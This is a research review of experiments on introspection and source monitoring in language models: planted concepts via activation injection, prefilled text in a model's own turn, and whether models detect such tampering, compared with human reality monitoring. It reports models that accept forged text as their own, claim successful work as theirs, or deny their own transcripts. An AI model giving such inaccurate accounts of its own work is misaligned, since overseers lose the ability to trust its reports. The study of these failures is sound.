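*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies open models and finds that in Gemma 3 27B, detecting an injection and identifying it depend on largely separate mechanisms. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Before post-training, the model reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. Training on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers can make such reports more accurate, but then a model's tendency to refuse can keep it from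 reporting what it has detected. Removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 11 to 64 percent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7 percent.

A system that responds to almost any disturbance can detect a problem without identifying its source. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes the objection that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input. If that is right, these models have the same limitation as the robot that mistook a broken meter for a battery problem.

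A state can also affect a model without the model reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), models behaved differently when researchers planted a state representing pain, and the state could still be read from their activations at the point where the answer formed. The models could be trained to name the state, but without that training they reported it no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one small excess of 2.2 percentage points.

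### Reporting a planted thought as something seen

Lindsey also planted an unrelated concept while Claude models read a sentence. The models could often repeat the sentence exactly and name the planted concept, so the injection hadn't simply overwritten the text. Keeping the input and the planted concept apart seems harder with images. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed six vision-language models a picture, planted a concept in some trials, and asked each model what it saw, whether anyone had injected a thought, and what the thought was.

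Only Gemma 3 27B could reliably identify planted concepts. In 35 percent of trials with a plain grey picture, it detected and named the concept without claiming to see it. It raised 3 false alarms in 972 trials with no planted concept. When asked only for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept 3 percent of the time, so asking about its thoughts led it to name the concept more often.

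Stronger injections made the model more likely to say that the concept was in the picture. It did so in none of the trials at a low strength, 23 percent at the standard strength, and 51 percent at twice the standard strength. Lindsey saw a similar effect in Claude, which described a faint speck of dust after a strong injection of "dust". The pattern resembles the threshold model of human imagination, in which people mistake an internal signal for perception if it is strong enough. But very strong injections also disrupt a model's answers in general, so confusion about the source may be only part of the damage.

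Real pictures of unrelated objects also interfered, reducing Gemma's rate of correct reports from 35 to 3 percent, although Gemma usually named the pictured object correctly. The threshold model doesn't predict this, since the brain adds signals only if they match. A closer test would pair a planted "dog" with a barely visible picture of a dog and check whether the language model reports seeing a dog more often than with either one alone.

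The opposite error also occurred. With a differently worded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93 percent of ordinary pictures, although nobody had injected one. When shown an apple, for example, it reported the thought "temptation". It had apparently mistaken its own association for a thought the experimenter had injected.

### Words the model never wrote

Chat formats label each piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model. Human memory has no such labels. They would make source monitoring trivial for a model if they were always accurate, but they show only which slot the text arrived in, and a developer can write anything in the model's slot, a practice called prefilling. The label is then false, and the model has to judge the source from other cues, as a person does.

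Lindsey forced Claude to answer "bread" when asked what word an unrelated sentence brought to mind, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually replied that it was an accident. If Lindsey had planted the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Planting a random concept did not have this effect, and neither did planting bread afterwards. The model was therefore using traces of what it had been about to say. These traces, which an experimenter can forge, are perhaps the closest thing in a language model to the traces of mental effort in human memory.

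In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into a model's output that contradicted its consistent preferences on harmless questions, such as whether it would choose indie games or blockbusters. When asked whether anyone had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where the text was inserted. It never disowned text it had written. With more explanation in the prompt and more reasoning, detection of tampered reasoning rose as high as 95 percent.

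Models seem to rely heavily on style when judging whether they wrote something. Claude models became much more likely to deny writing inserted reasoning when another model had rephrased it. In transcripts of coding work, GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by accident. Such cues help when they happen to be related to authorship, but they can also mislead a model about its own work. Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful coding transcripts.

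The models rarely used this ability unless asked. When told only to continue a conversation in which a turn had been replaced, they almost never mentioned the replacement. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) measures unprompted reactions because direct questions about tampering push models towards answering "yes". A model can also change its behaviour without reporting the tampering. In about a quarter of the trials with tampered reasoning or a false earlier turn, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but still said the inserted text was its own.

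### A faulty sensor as a third source

Reality monitoring distinguishes information the mind generated from information that came from outside. A frozen camera's picture comes from outside but is out of date, so a model that tracked sources perfectly would attribute the picture to the camera and still reach for a block that was no longer there. Gershman's discriminator would have the same weakness. It learns to reject the brain's own simulations, but an old frame was once real sensory data, so the discriminator would classify it as real. It would need to learn from examples of channel faults to reject the frame.

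Source monitoring would be more useful for catching the model's own mistakes. If an agent writes down an observation it invented, it later needs to distinguish that observation from what its tools returned.

The cues people use have counterparts in models to varying degrees, and only some of them would help with a frozen camera:

| Human cue | Counterpart in models | Would it reveal a frozen camera? |
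|---|---|---|
| Strength and detail of a sensation | Partial, since Gemma reported stronger planted concepts as seen | No, an old frame is as sharp as a new one |
| Traces of mental effort | Partial, since earlier activations affected which words Claude accepted as its own | No, the model did not generate the frame |
| Time and place | Position in the conversation, plus any timestamps | Only if the timestamp shows when the camera took the picture |
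| Expected result of one's own movement | A robot's commands and joint readings, if the model compares them with the picture | Yes, once the arm moves |
| Other knowledge and witnesses | Other sensors, tools and facts from training | Yes, if they are accurate and independent of the camera |

Text has no clear counterpart to the difference between a heard voice and inner speech. When a language model processes text, a word the user typed and the same word generated by the model are identical tokens, distinguished only by their positions and the surrounding text.

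Psychologists usually treat how people compare a movement with its expected result as a separate topic, called self-monitoring. In a typical experiment, people move a hand while watching either accurate or distorted video of it, and judge whether the movement is theirs. This task is much closer to detecting a channel fault than remembering words is, as was the one in which people corrected for a rotated cursor but not for their own reaching errors. Lavallé and colleagues found that both kinds of monitoring involve part of the cerebellum, which suggests that they share some mechanisms. This evidence again relies on the lenient threshold.

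Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with failing sight have hallucinations, may be the human case most like a robot with a broken camera. Dijkstra and colleagues point out that these patients generally know that what they see isn't real. The images themselves may give no sign of this, so the patients presumably rely on other evidence, such as touch, what other people tell them, and the knowledge that their eyes are failing.
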